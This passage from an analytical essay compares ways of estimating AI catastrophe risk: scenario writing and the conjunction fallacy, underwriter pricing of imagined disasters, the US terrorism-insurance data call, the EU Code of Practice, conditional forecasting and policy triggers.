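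Adding events to a scenario makes it less likely, but readers tend to judge it more likely. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn of this effect in AI scenarios in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper. The classic example is the Linda problem, which Marcus used against AI 2027. Adding a seventh step at 80% lowers the scenario's probability to 21%, but may make the story more convincing because the reader now sees how the fifth step led to the sixth.

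Scenario writers can reply that a scenario doesn't have to come true exactly as written to be useful. A government preparing for a crippling cyberattack hardly cares whether it starts with a phishing email or a bribed employee. Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of several independent routes succeeds by multiplying together the chances that each one fails and subtracting the result from 1. With 30 routes that each have a 5% chance of success, the answer is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. A class of scenarios can therefore be probable even when each scenario in it is unlikely.

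This is a good reply, but it assumes the routes are independent. Suppose all 30 require AI to automate AI research, which has a 50% chance, and each then has an independent 10% chance of leading to the harm. Each route still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>), or 48%, because all 30 fail if the automation never happens. Adding more routes that require it could never raise the figure above 50%. Someone who defends a scenario as one of many should therefore say which assumptions the scenarios share.

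Dependence between the steps of a story can also make the whole story more likely, as it does for the later AI systems in AI 2027. SaferAI's experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which accounts for some of this dependence.

### Vivid stories and false precision

Montgomery and Nelson also worry that planners who do not know the probabilities often stop estimating them and concentrate on consequences. Frightening stories can then lead officials to treat what is possible as if it were probable, or to judge every later proposal against the first scenario they read. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's point that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for it meant keeping weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

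But they don't recommend relying on probabilities alone, because officials tend to treat small ones as zero. Before the attacks of September 2001, American agencies received warnings about the use of aircraft as weapons, thought such a plot highly unlikely and did not act. Earlier that year, players in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, had found that hospitals had no room for a surge of patients, which was worth knowing however unlikely a smallpox attack was.

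Part of their remedy is to change as little about the present as possible, for example by excluding scenarios that need machine learning methods nobody has invented yet. This rule is reasonable for a story set a year or two ahead, but a writer who applied it strictly in 2020 to a story about 2026 would have ruled out AI that completes 12-hour software tasks.

Numbers have faults that are harder to notice. The $47.5 million in the ransomware example is the product of six guesses, although it looks like a measurement. If each guess were half the true value, the true figure would be 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times as high (provided that no probability would exceed 100%). The total also covers only the routes that somebody listed. Risk modellers normally add a "leak" term to allow for routes they have missed. Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity, in effect assuming that they missed none.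 They also expect their method to understate the risk where rare, extreme losses make up much of the total.

SaferAI's best argument for numerical risk estimates holds even if the estimates are inaccurate. In 1975 American nuclear regulators published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 developed from such events. The regulators later set a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years, which for a hundred reactors means less than one a century on average.

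Writing down every assumption could help in the same way with AI, because critics could then dispute a particular step. But people who model AI misuse have much less data than reactor analysts, who could count how often pumps and valves failed. An estimate that rests mainly on opinion can stay wrong for longer.

### Narrators and underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write a detailed account of a catastrophe and a separate group of underwriters, who usually price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency then publishes the story with the revised estimates, and the writers start on the next one. The aim is for people to at least imagine and price harms that nobody had thought of before.

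In one example scenario, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. Underwriters can use these details to estimate specific costs, such as medical treatment or the closure of the subway. The details also show where someone could have intervened, perhaps by monitoring AI systems for dangerous requests or checking laboratory stocks.

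The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average annual loss is the average number of catastrophes in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. If the underwriters expect one event in 50 years, with an average loss of $50 billion, the result is $1 billion a year.

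No single year's loss would equal that average. If events occur at random, about 98 years in 100 pass without one. Over 50 years, there is a 37% chance of no event and a 26% chance of two or more. A government that saved $1 billion a year could face a $50 billion bill in the third year. The average helps the government compare this risk with others, but the government would need the full distribution of losses to decide how much to keep in reserve.

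Separating the two jobs is a good idea, because people who have worked on a story for weeks are poorly placed to judge its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the underwriters to temper exaggerated fears. Their mathematics shows how this would help if underwriters made smaller errors about more extreme stories, but not that they would. A vivid account might sway the underwriters too. Researchers could check by giving half of them the full story and the other half a bare outline. If the underwriters who read the full story estimated a higher frequency, the extra detail would have misled them.

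Because of the conjunction problem, an attack in those particular subway cars on one particular February morning has practically no chance of happening. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding their losses counts the overlap twice.

The formula fits sudden catastrophes, because Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out risks that build up slowly. It therefore does not cover the insurers' story or *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also treats catastrophes as independent. They accept that this is unrealistic, since the discovery of one weakness can lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. If every catastrophe had a 50% chance of setting off another of the same size, each original catastrophe would become 1 / (1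 − 0.5) = 2 on average, including itself, and the expected loss would double to $2 billion a year.

The paper also calculates how far an analyst who ignores imagined events would underestimate the risk. If she happened to think of 30% of the $1 billion risk above, her estimate would be $700 million a year too low. But the calculation measures her error against the underwriters' own estimate, so it shows that imagining more events raises the estimate, not that it makes the estimate more accurate.

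### The terrorism exercise

American insurers already estimate the losses from a hypothetical scenario every year. After the attacks of 2001, Congress created a programme under which certain insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the annual "data call" that the Treasury added in 2016. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

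In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly the cloud service recovers. An earlier modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4–7 million a year.

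Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, partly because of the scale. More than 700 insurers seem to have taken part in 2017, whereas 57 firms joined the scenario exercises that the insurance market Lloyd's ran in 2023. Insurers would also get regular practice at pricing harms they have never seen. A trial would cost little, so it would be worthwhile even if the first estimates were poor.

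The precedent covers only half of the calculation, however, because the Treasury asks mainly for losses, not likelihoods. An insurer can use its policies to calculate what it would owe if a data centre burned down, but not to estimate how often terrorists will attack one. Without that likelihood, even a careful estimate of losses cannot establish the average annual loss. The $240 billion attack would cause an average loss of $2.4 billion a year if it happened once in 100 years, but $24 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years.

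Losses from AI would be hard to estimate too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack data on the frequency and severity of AI losses, and proposes a federal database of AI incidents. The database would help first with common, modest harms, but records of many small failures may be of little use in estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

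Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, so that an AI exercise might have to be far larger than the existing one. Insurers know about losses such as burned buildings and medical bills because people insure against them, but they don't cover a graduate's failure to find a first job or a loss of public trust in elections. An AI exercise would therefore also need economists and public agencies to estimate those losses.

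### Stories and estimates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice also combines the two approaches. It calls on developers both to estimate systemic risks, as the law defines them, and to write scenarios for them. The main risks are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Murray and colleagues designed their method with all of these in mind but have tested it mostly on cyber offence.

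The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises AI companies to write cyberattack scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, and then to use these scenarios to test their safeguards. An estimate tied to a specific scenario is easier to question than a general score, because a regulator can ask which stage of the attack the safeguards would stop.

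But the developer then writes the scenarios, estimates the risk and wants to release the product, so it could choose scenarios that its safeguards handle well without writing anything untrue. Regulators could reduce this problem by supplying some of the scenarios, as the Treasury does for insurers, and by asking outsiders for a second set of estimates. Even then, a developer could cover all the main risks thoroughly without considering the clerks, because mass unemployment is not one of those risks.

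### Forecasts with a condition attached

Another way to combine stories and numbers is to use scenarios to choose questions for forecasters. Metaculus tried this in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in the speed of takeoff and in how much laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts identified developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the organisers turned these into forecasting questions.

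One question was whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median conditional forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on the assumed policy towards computer hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so a difference of one or two participants might explain much of the 17-point gap. The organisers asked readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative.

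The conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend can also help estimate a policy's value. Suppose forecasters give a 12% chance that AI-assisted hackers will cause a long national power cut if Parliament does not pass a security law, and 7% if it does. If the power cut would cost £10 billion, the law would save £500 million on average, which ministers can compare with the cost of the law.

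The condition needs careful wording because Parliament is more likely to pass such a law after hackers have nearly succeeded. A forecaster who hears only that the law has passed might therefore conclude that the danger is high and answer 15%, which would make the law look harmful. The organisers could avoid this by asking what would happen if Parliament passed the law next month for unrelated reasons. Even then, they could check only one of the two forecasts against events, because Parliament will either pass the law or not.

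### Triggers for a change of plan

Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing plans that assume slow progress once AI either independently completes software projects that take several weeks or does more than half of AI research. The evidence used should depend on the policy, so safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to changes in the labour market.

Triggers let people who disagree about the odds of a scenario still agree on a plan. A department that doubts the Take-Off scenario can decide now what it would do if the early signs appeared, but it has to define those signs carefully. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would pass 120 hours, or three working weeks, in early 2027. But that measure requires only a 50% success rate, so an official who took the trigger to mean reliable work would say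 it had not been met.

A risk model can help choose the threshold. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, with 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion once a model passes a certain test score. Regulators could require a review at that score. The threshold would be only as reliable as the estimates behind it, but an unnecessary review would do far less harm than a ban that turned out not to be needed.

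Slow harms pose a different problem, because a government may need years to act after a trigger is reached. Suppose graduate hiring falls by 10% a year and a benefits reform takes two years to introduce. If the ministry starts work when hiring is down 20%, hiring will be down about 35% when the new benefits arrive. To have them ready by the time hiring is down 20%, the ministry would have to start when it had fallen by about 1%, which nobody could yet tell from an ordinary bad month.
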